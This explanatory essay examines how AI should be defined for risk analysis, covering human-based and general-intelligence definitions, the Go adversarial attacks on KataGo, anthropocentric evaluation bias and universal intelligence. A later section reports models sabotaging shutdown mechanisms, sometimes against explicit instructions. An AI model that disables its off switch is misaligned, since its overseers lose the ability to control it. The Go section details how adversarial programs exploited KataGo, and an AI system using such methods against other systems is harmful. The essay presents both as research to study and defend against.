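# Defining AI for risk analysis without requiring human likeness or general intelligence

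## What must a definition of AI do in risk analysis?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the common name for a wide variety of computer systems. Some resemble people, at least on the surface, such as ChatGPT, a conversational model that answers questions in ordinary language and writes poems on request. Others do not, such as a protein-design model, which is trained on biological data and outputs only strings of letters that stand for amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Anyone analyzing how AI could cause serious harm has to decide which of these two systems to count as AI, and on what grounds.

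There is no agreed definition of AI. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, notes that the term covers systems that play games, write text, generate fake videos, predict protein structures and diagnose eye diseases, and that these carry very different risks. Yet many familiar definitions compare machines with people, and many accounts of catastrophic risk start from a machine that equals or beats people at nearly everything. The first approach requires human likeness and the second requires breadth, and a system can have either without the other.

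### Definitions that start from people

The best-known test comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he thought the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and it does well if the interrogator guesses wrong about as often as before.

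Turing himself raised the objection to his imitation game that matters most for risk, which is that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine can in fact play the game well. So failing the game is evidence of very little, even though succeeding is evidence of intelligence. A protein-design model would fail at the first typed question, but we couldn't infer from that what its proteins could do.

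Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined AI by the task rather than the machine. Schuett quotes his 1969 definition of AI as the science of making machines do things "that would require intelligence if done by men". The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a close variant in 1990, as did the British government's Office for AI in 2019. Protein design probably qualifies, since a person would need intelligence to do it. But the boundary depends on what people find impressive, which changes over time. John McCarthy, another founder, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more".

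Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig put some order into all this in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They looked at how eight other textbooks defined the field and sorted the definitions along two lines, thinking against acting and human against rational. That gives four approaches, which Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, spell out as follows:

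- Thinking humanly means processing information in ways inspired by human cognition.
- Acting humanly means doing what people do, though perhaps by quite different means, such as hard-wired rules. Turing's game and Minsky's formula belong here.
- Thinking rationally means drawing correct inferences, by deductive logic or statistics for example.
- Acting rationally means accomplishing a specified task or goal, by methods that may look very strange to a person.

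The protein-design model fits easily under acting rationally, since that category considers only whether its proteins do what the designer wanted. Definitions that leave out human beings are not unusual. In 2003, Latanya Sweeney applied the scheme to 996 research works that the textbook cites and placed 987 of them on the rational side.

### Narrow, general-purpose, general, superintelligent

Narrow AI, or a specialised system, performs one task or a small family of related tasks. It can be highly skilled, like a program that plays only Go but beats the world champion. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of research on existential risk from AI, describes how developers for years mostly trained a separate model for each task. With language models, developers instead train one model on a very large body of text to predict the next word. They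 can then train it a little further for a particular job (fine-tuning), or a user can describe the job in the input (prompting). Through prompting alone, OpenAI's GPT-3 could add numbers, summarise documents, answer questions and write essays. Such a model is general-purpose AI, meaning a model or system that can competently perform many different tasks, whether or not it matches humans at them.

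Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a higher standard, requiring a system to match or exceed humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary considerably. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" as its standard and scores systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. It describes the AI of 2025 as narrower than an educated person overall but far better at some tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival AGI definitions, calls this result "jagged", with high scores for knowledge but critical deficits in storing long-term memories. It also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether a system that only answers prompts, without acting on its own, could qualify, an ambiguity that matters for risk.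 *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard itself, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "superintelligence" goes further, to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". An earlier version of the idea is the "ultraintelligent machine" that the statistician I. J. Good imagined in the 1960s, which would surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. Much of the literature on catastrophic risk grew out of this argument, which helps explain why so much of it assumes broad capability.

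Bostrom's definition of superintelligence measures a system against people but allows it to be entirely unlike them. Burden et al. report that he deliberately left open how a superintelligence might be built, and that he argued a highly intelligent system could have goals no person would recognise as sensible. They also describe a later shift from AGI and superintelligence towards "transformative AI", a term defined by the size of AI's effects on society. Researchers had found the older concepts vague, and had come to think that some existential risks from AI do not depend on AGI or superintelligence.

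### Definitions for building, studying and regulating

Matthijs Maas's literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, including about twenty wordings for AGI alone. Maas starts by asking what people need a definition for, and thinks that asking which one is right is a poor question. People who want to build AI need a definition that identifies their field and its long-range goals. People who want to study its effects need one that connects the technology with its developers, its uses and the society around it. Regulators need one that fixes which systems a rule applies to. Risk analysis falls between studying and regulating AI, so a definition that serves an engineer well may be of little use for it.

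Maas sorts the terms for advanced AI into four families. The most familiar family describes advanced AI by its form and includes AGI, superintelligence and general-purpose AI. These terms are easy to grasp and let the public debate the goals that AI companies openly profess, but they carry cultural baggage and are hard to measure. Maas's deeper objection is that they can miss what matters for safety, which is what a system can do and the consequences. Dangerous abilities may appear in systems that are not fully general, or may be unlike anything a human does.

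Another family of definitions identifies AI by how it is developed. Maas counts at least eleven proposed routes, from simulating a brain in software to training existing kinds of model with ever more computing power. One definition of a "frontier model" covers any broadly adaptable model whose training used more than a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is precise and easy to check, but the amount of computation may not track the abilities that cause concern.

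One family of terms, which includes transformative AI, defines AI by its effects on society. Those effects may be visible only after people have used a system widely, which is late for a warning. The remaining family defines AI by dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, at deception or at helping someone obtain weapons. Nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance. Maas still thinks this family may be the most promising for regulators, but concedes that many of its terms need more work before a legislature could use them.

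### The parts of a risk

Other industries have long had a way of taking risks apart, and it suits AI well enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, write it as an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, and its term in the equation stands for how severe and common that danger is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or other systems are subject to the hazard. Vulnerability is how easily the hazard damages them. The multiplication sign means only that the factors interact, so the equation is a guide to thinking rather than a way to calculate a number. To calculate an overall figure, an analyst would also have to weight each hazard by its probability.

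Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the factors with a chemical plant. Its owners can reduce the hazard by switching to less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing. The researchers also offer an extended version that divides the whole by "ability to cope", the capacity to manage an accident and recover from it. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, that capacity might be zero, and the risk would then have no upper limit.

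Human likeness and generality are not factors in the risk equation, though either can change the size of the hazard. A machine that passes for a person is useful for fraud, and a machine that can do many things can do more kinds of harm. If it is capable enough in enough fields, it may also leave people with no good way to cope. But these are claims about how particular systems become dangerous, and each needs evidence. Writing them into the definition would assume they are true before the analysis has tested them.

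The equation also gives a reason to examine both systems from the opening example. A popular chatbot has enormous exposure, but the harm in any one conversation is usually small. A protein-design model may have a few thousand users. Its hazard depends on which proteins it can help make, and if a dangerous one got out, the people exposed would not be the model's users. Hendrycks and Mazeika are mainly concerned with very capable future systems, yet their examples of AI as a weapon come from simulated or automated air combat and from drug discovery, both specialised fields.

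### Missing the dangerous, catching the harmless

A definition used to decide which systems get attention can leave out dangerous systems or include harmless ones. Lawyers call these faults under-inclusiveness and over-inclusiveness. Schuett includes avoiding each of them among six requirements for a good legal definition, which he draws from European and American law and from good legislative practice. He then assesses existing definitions of AI against all six, and says that the assessments are his own judgement.

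| Requirement | What it demands | Schuett's verdict on existing definitions of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leaves out cases that need no regulation | Fail: game-playing programs pursue goals too |
| Not under-inclusive | Takes in the cases that do need regulation | Fail, for some definitions |
| Precise | Makes clear whether a given case falls under it | Fail: "intelligence" and "goal" are themselves hard to define |
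| Understandable | Lets people without expert knowledge apply it, at least in principle | Debatable |
| Practicable | Takes little effort and relies on information people typically have | Debatable: courts could not run Turing's test for every case |
| Flexible | Survives technical progress | Pass |

Schuett's example of under-inclusiveness is a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. If AI means a system that achieves its goals, this car is not AI, even though its failure is what makes it dangerous. Turing's test would exclude all self-driving cars because they do not converse. Schuett concludes that lawmakers should stop using the word AI to fix the scope of a rule and should instead name the techniques, uses and capabilities that produce the risk. He recommends combining several of these elements because none is sufficient by itself. For example, an industrial robot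 and a vending machine can both move physical objects, but only the robot poses much risk.

Not all of this carries over from law to risk analysis. Schuett's rule against over-inclusiveness rests on proportionality, the principle that a law should impose no more than its aim requires. Analyzing a harmless system imposes nothing on anyone and only wastes some time. Leaving out a dangerous system is worse, because nobody may look at it again. This is a reason to start with a broad definition, though not one so broad that it includes every spreadsheet.

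Both errors become more likely when a definition relies on a proxy, an easily named feature that stands in for the danger. Maas gives two examples from outside AI. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade as computers improved. Human likeness and generality would also be proxies if analysts used them to decide what is dangerous.

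There is some evidence that policy writers define AI by comparison with humans more often than researchers do. Krafft and colleagues surveyed two groups of AI researchers in 2019, of 98 and 86 people, and read 40 policy documents from governments, companies and other organisations. Of the 18 researchers who wrote their own definition, 72% gave a rational one. In the second survey, which offered a choice of ready-made definitions, 65% preferred a rational one. In the policy documents, 57% of the definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

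The researchers also agreed fairly well on concrete cases. About 80% counted automated licence-plate readers as AI and 74% counted software that compares police booking photographs, whereas earlier research had found that municipal employees did not regard either technology as AI. Krafft and colleagues infer that human-centred definitions may lead regulators to focus on hypothetical future machines rather than systems already in use.

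That inference is plausible, but the surveys do not test it. The sample of written definitions is tiny, the data are from 2019, and the documents were mostly ethics guidelines and policy papers, not statutes. Krafft and colleagues also associate existential threats with human-like AI, and discrimination and inequality with existing technology. They asked whether each issue was relevant to AI (42% of researchers agreed for existential threats, and over 80% for each of the others), but not whether a threat to humanity would have to come from a human-like machine.

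They recommend an OECD definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue objectives set by people. They like it because it covers the licence-plate reader. It would presumably also cover the protein-design model. Schuett considers definitions of this type highly over-inclusive, since many systems produce outputs that influence their surroundings but need no regulation.

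## What goes wrong when humans are the yardstick?

Comparing machines with people, though often harmless, leads to three mistakes in risk analysis. Analysts may rank all minds on a single scale with human intelligence as one point on it, assume that machines fail where people fail, or ascribe human motives to machines. An analyst can avoid one of these mistakes and still make the others, and each can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is.

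### One scale for every mind

Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence seem to form a single scale, with human-level intelligence in the middle. A narrow system ranks below humans on this scale even if it outperforms all of them at its task, because it can do only that task. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this the linear model and argue that its midpoint, human-level intelligence, is a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard".

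The human standard shifts, as McCarthy complained. Playing chess well, for example, stopped counting as a peak of intellect once computers could do it. The standard is also vague, because nobody knows how to add up a mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Suppose an analyst lists every kind of cognitive task, weights each one, tests a system on all of them and gets a score of 3.56. Another analyst could choose equally sensible weights and get a very different score. Finally, the standard is arguably unprincipled, because it favours whatever our species happens to be good at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, so it is unclear why humans should be the standard instead of apes.

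Their deeper objection is that the scale may have nothing to measure. Psychologists have long inferred a general factor of intelligence, known as *g*, from the way people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews the criticisms of this inference. The main statistical criticism is that many causal arrangements besides a single common cause would explain the pattern, and the method cannot distinguish between them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without consulting this literature. Even if *g* is real, it is a fact about one species. Language models can already beat the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this obviously doesn't make the models AGI.

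The scale does have some merit, though. *A Definition of AGI* cites two 2024 studies which found that the abilities of a variety of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computation used to train them. A single number may therefore predict quite a lot about language models built in much the same way, but we would learn very little from it about a protein-design model.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that the philosopher Susan Schneider calls a system a "savant" if it exceeds people at some things and falls well short of them at others. Her example is chatbots, which far surpass us in some ways but struggle with tasks as basic as counting. A savant would have to get worse at what it does best to qualify as what she calls strict AGI, a system indistinguishable from a normal person on ordinary tasks. Schneider warns that people who expect a humanlike machine to arrive before superintelligence,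 as a sign that it is near, might be caught off guard.

Many autistic people object to the word "savant", and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own term is "strange intelligence". The less an intelligence resembles ours, the stranger it is. An octopus is stranger than a dog, and an AI system is stranger than either. They admit that the term still compares machines with people, but it describes how much machines resemble us without ranking them. They expect AI to stay strange because its architecture and goals are so unlike ours, but language models could turn out less strange than that because they learn from human writing.

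Comparing AI systems with humans can lead a risk analyst to underestimate or overestimate them. A system that is less capable than people overall can seem like a problem for later, even if it is already far better than anyone at the one task that causes the harm. A system that passes an exam written for people can seem to have all the other abilities of a person who passes it. For example, a student who gets top marks in a virology exam can probably also learn to handle a pipette, but we can't infer this about a model that gets the same marks.

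### The most careful human yardstick

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is the best-developed attempt to measure machines against people. It takes its structure from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from more than a century of test results. Hendrycks and colleagues test ten broad abilities and give each a maximum of 10%, so only a system that has mastered all ten scores 100%. Their results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, look like this:

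| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

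GPT-5's score in the table also depends heavily on the weights, which is the problem Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe. If only the first four abilities counted, GPT-5 would get 36 points out of 40, or 90%. If only speed and the three kinds of memory counted, it would get 11 out of 40, or about 28%.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total score could be misleading. They call their weights one of many possible configurations and recommend reporting a system's whole capability profile. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on storing memories, and so would have a form of amnesia. They also describe "capability contortions", in which developers use one strength to make up for a weakness elsewhere. For example, a model that cannot store what it learns may be able to hold a very long text in working memory and consult it each time. This works up to a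 point, but it can make a system look more general than it is.

A simpler limitation is that nobody designed the score to measure danger. It includes the ability to keep a musical beat but not the ability to break into a computer network. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition is thoroughly human-based, do not treat AGI as the point at which danger begins. They separately list strategically important types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids or financial systems.

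In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues object to using humans as the standard. They argue that we call Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, good at chess because we compare him with other people, who are bad at it. He is not good compared with the best programs, and writing a program that beats him is no longer especially hard. In their view, people are specialists in the skills that helped our ancestors survive, and seem general to themselves only because they can't see their blind spots.

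Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the formal notion of acting well in every computable environment. They said a human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of any of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

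Much of this dispute is about the word "general", and a risk analyst doesn't need to settle it, because whether the human brain is general in principle makes little difference to a potential victim. The human standard is also harder to remove than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. They still use humans to define their proposed goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, which is a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't.

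### Beaten by a bad player

The clearest evidence that machines fail in ways people don't comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. It had learned mainly by playing against itself and was far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat it without playing good Go.

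The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could feed any position into KataGo's neural network and see the output, but had no access to the network's inner workings. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points under the rules for computer Go. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games, so they trained another.

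The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour even on expensive home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

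This adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its trick by studying its games. He then used the trick, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

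From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by starting a small share of the program's practice games (0.08% at first) from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The old adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, adding about half as much training as it had already had, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 steps of search.

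Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- They attacked newer versions of KataGo, which had practised on many more ring positions. A fresh adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 steps of search. Another found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against an earlier version at 512 steps.
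- They ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist. The final version coped with nearly everything it had already met. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation, beat it in 81% of games at 512 steps.
- They replaced the type of neural network inside the program, in case the design was to blame. Ring attacks beat the new design too.

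They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never learn to judge rings correctly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and both teams found that more search helps somewhat. But Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should have been an easy case. The rules allow only a limited set of moves, the game is adversarial, and the programs are far better than people. A beginner can learn to defend against the ring attack from a simple explanation.

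A person who could beat every professional would not keep losing to a trick that amateurs can see through. A safety tester who relies on human experience might therefore check a program on the positions that strong players find difficult, find nothing wrong and declare it reliable. Wang and colleagues mention automated trading and self-driving cars as areas where such a failure could have dire consequences.

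The opposite error is to conclude from the silly loss that the program was never any good. Critics of image-recognition systems often argue this way, because a change no person would notice can make a system mislabel a picture. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that people lack intelligence. Despite its blind spot, KataGo still beats every professional who doesn't know the trick. If it were controlling a weapon, the blind spot would do little to protect anyone who hadn't found it.

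### What a failed test proves

General-purpose models have surprising weaknesses too, and it is not always clear what a low score means. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute about letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. One team found that language models matched or beat the average person at these puzzles. Other researchers shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. The first team replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting letters' positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool for running code. The models may therefore have failed at counting rather than analogy.

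Philosophers distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a test, from competence, which is what it could do under ideal conditions. A student can do well without competence by cheating, or do badly despite competence because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers are quick to say that a language model's good result may not reflect real ability, but much slower to say that a bad result may understate it.

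Millière and Rathkopf identify two types of anthropocentric bias. One, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is the assumption that a model which fails a test must lack the ability being tested. The model may have failed for another reason. In one experiment, researchers asked models which of two sentences was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". Models often did worse at answering this question than at assigning a higher probability to the correct sentence. They could track the grammar, but judging it explicitly was an extra task.

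Comparisons between people and models can be unfair when the test conditions differ. In one study, humans beat language models at complicated nested sentences, but only the humans had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the humans or better. The amount of computation also matters, because a model that fails when it has to answer at once may succeed when it can write out intermediate steps.

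The other bias is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model which succeeds by non-human means has not really succeeded. Suppose a model learns a general method of addition that no person uses. Millière and Rathkopf argue that it can add, because its method works on new numbers, unlike a memorised table of sums. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, quotes a sceptic who says that computers solved chess by "brute force rather than general cognition", but computers beat human players whether or not that is true.

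Risk analysis can be even less strict about method than Millière and Rathkopf are. They are interested in competence, so they need to know whether a method generalises. Someone assessing a hazard should also consider this, since it determines what else the system might do. But a recipe for a nerve agent would still be dangerous if the system had only memorised it, without any real understanding of chemistry.

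Both biases lead people to underestimate a system. If a laboratory records a model as safe because it gave a useless answer to a request for help with an attack, the laboratory may just have asked badly. People can also overestimate a system, and Millière and Rathkopf think that many researchers judge models severely to avoid doing so. A model that writes a fluent, confident protocol for an experiment may be unable to predict whether the experiment would work, and someone who judges it as they would a person who wrote that way will overestimate the danger. The only remedy is to test the model on the task itself, under varied conditions, and with as much help as a determined user could give it.

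Human performance is also easy to idealise. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the habit of judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of grammar tests, where people expect near-perfect scores from a neural network but excuse human mistakes as slips.

### Machines with human motives

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why people are tempted to ascribe human motives to machines. People predict one another by asking what they would do themselves. This works because human brains share the same basic design, but it goes wrong with anything designed differently. Yudkowsky gives the example of old science-fiction magazine covers that show a monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists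 never asked why a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find her attractive.

He pictures a vast space of possible minds, in which all human minds occupy one tiny region. An AI could be anywhere in the rest of that space, so the question of what AIs will want has no single answer. An AI system might be kind, cruel or neither, and its makers would have to give it any human motive they wanted it to have. This is a reason to doubt both the optimists who assume that a clever machine will be wise and the films in which it rebels out of resentment.

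Yudkowsky, however, keeps the single scale. In the same essay he complains that people treat the village idiot and Einstein as the two ends of intelligence, when on a scale of all minds they would be almost the same point. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would deny that any such scale exists. Someone can refuse to attribute human motives to machines and still rank them on the same scale as people.

Looking for human motives can make a dangerous system seem safe. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks that worries about AI come from confusing recent advances with the far harder job of building "sentient volitional intelligence". This is reassuring only if a system needs feelings and a will to be dangerous. Yudkowsky answers that a machine could destroy people without hating them, if it had a use for the atoms they are made of. A less exotic system, such as a protein-design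 model, can be dangerous without wanting anything, because what its proteins do depends on who is using it.

The reverse error has become common now that people can converse with models. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies describing AI failures in human terms, such as deception, scheming or self-preservation, make stronger claims than their evidence supports. They don't reject this vocabulary, and they take the dangers seriously.

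Gupta and colleagues discuss experiments in which models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, in some cases after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Other researchers later found that much of this apparent self-preservation came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Gupta and colleagues also discuss probes, which are detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Probes can flag honest text if it involves high stakes or a villainous character.

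Gupta and colleagues ran experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on narrow material makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Other AI models usually judge whether an answer is harmful. When the researchers changed only the judge and the scoring rules for one set of answers, the share rated as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on merely unpopular tastes in art and design, and 5.88% of its coherent answers were then rated as misaligned. Researchers who report a rate of a few per cent therefore have to show that they have found more than the effects of scoring choices or unpopular tastes.

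Part of the problem is that words for human abilities are used to describe AI systems. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) mentions a paper that took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination". Readers who see that word then assume the model has the rest of what human imagination involves.

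The shutdown experiments remain relevant to risk even if a badly worded prompt caused the behaviour, because the model still disabled its off switch. But the cause affects what to expect next. If the wording is to blame, better wording should mostly cure the problem. If the model is pursuing some goal that shutdown would frustrate, better wording might only teach it to hide the behaviour. An analyst can prepare for the wrong case by settling on a human motive too early, or by dismissing the behaviour on the grounds that machines have no motives.

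### What the human comparison is good for

A great advantage of human baselines is that we can measure them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the human-based family of AGI definitions highly because it draws on a century of work on test design and specifies its reference group exactly. A percentage on a new test means little until we know how people do on it. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of AI benchmarks in which eight of the nine safety tests had no human baseline, which they consider a fault.

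Even research on mistakes that humans would not make depends on comparisons with humans. Tseng and colleagues call a Go program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit losing blunders that a person would not. Millière and Rathkopf accept that the study of language models has to begin with human abilities, because we know those best. They ask only that we use human abilities as a template when looking for abilities in machines, not as a condition a machine must meet before we credit it with any.

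Risk analysts have another reason to consider people, because a hazard usually has to get past someone to do harm. A program that finds flaws in software is dangerous largely to the extent that it finds them faster than the people who repair them. A fraudulent message has to convince its reader. The relevant comparison in such cases is with the specific people doing the job, using whatever tools they have. An educated adult's average over ten abilities is a poor substitute for that comparison.

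Human defenders can also exploit a machine's strangeness, as the Go expert did when he beat a program that no professional could beat by normal play. But he learned the trick from an adversarial program, which his team trained for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on a single graphics processor, querying a copy of KataGo as often as they liked. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo for about three years by then, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had ever used the trick.

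## Can intelligence be measured without reference to humans?

Several researchers have tried to define intelligence so that one measure works for a person, an octopus and a Go program. Their proposals more or less succeed in avoiding reference to humans, but some still measure general ability. A system that is extremely good at one dangerous task can score very low on a measure that averages over many tasks.

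### Reward in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a single scale for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. IQ scores can't be used for this because they are relative to a group of other people. Legg and Hutter condensed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and other experts into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives information and acts, and an environment is whatever it interacts with, such as a game or a puzzle.

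The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The guess is the action, the sight of the coins is the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. Guessing one head every time is the best strategy if the coins are fair, but an intelligent player will eventually notice if they are biased and change strategy. Legg and Hutter use rewards rather than instructions because many agents don't understand language, which is also why animal trainers use rewards.

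Their formula adds up an agent's success over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent. The formula describes it only by what it does after each possible series of events, so its inner workings don't matter.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is never more than 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
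- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means that we add up the results for every environment whose behaviour a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

K is called Kolmogorov complexity. It is low for a string of a trillion zeros, which a very short program can print, and high for a long random string, which usually can't be printed by any program much shorter than the string itself.

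The weights have to differ because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests already rely on this principle. Most people expect 10 to follow 2, 4, 6, 8. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1 to 4, and it produces 58 when k is 5. An examiner marks 58 wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated.

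None of this refers to humans. The environments are not a selection of things people do, the weights come from the lengths of programs, and the rewards come from the environments. A person pressing buttons on a keyboard could be one of the agents, but would have no special status. Legg and Hutter aren't sure that a person would do very well, since much of the human brain processes information from human senses. AIXI, a theoretical agent, would get the highest score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could carry out that calculation, so AIXI can't be built.

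The formula also avoids the mistake of excluding systems that succeed by non-human means. Legg and Hutter would call even an impractically large look-up table intelligent if it did well in all these environments.

Specialised systems, however, score badly on Legg and Hutter's measure. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess is only one environment and gets little weight because it is complex. Deep Blue fails at nearly everything else, including very simple games. It therefore scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off and usually repeats the best one.

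In Legg and Hutter's measure, every ten extra bits of complexity divide an environment's weight by 1,024, so being brilliant in a complicated field such as protein design would add almost nothing to a system's total. Legg and Hutter consider this the right result because they want to measure general intelligence, but a risk analyst would find it worrying.

### Who chooses the weights?

An obvious objection is that nobody can calculate the score. To find K, we would have to know that no shorter program gives the same result, but some programs run forever and there is no general method for telling which ones. Legg and Hutter accept this. They say they have written a definition, not a test, but that a test could approximate it by generating random programs, trying the agent in the environments these describe, and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness later developed a practical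 approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

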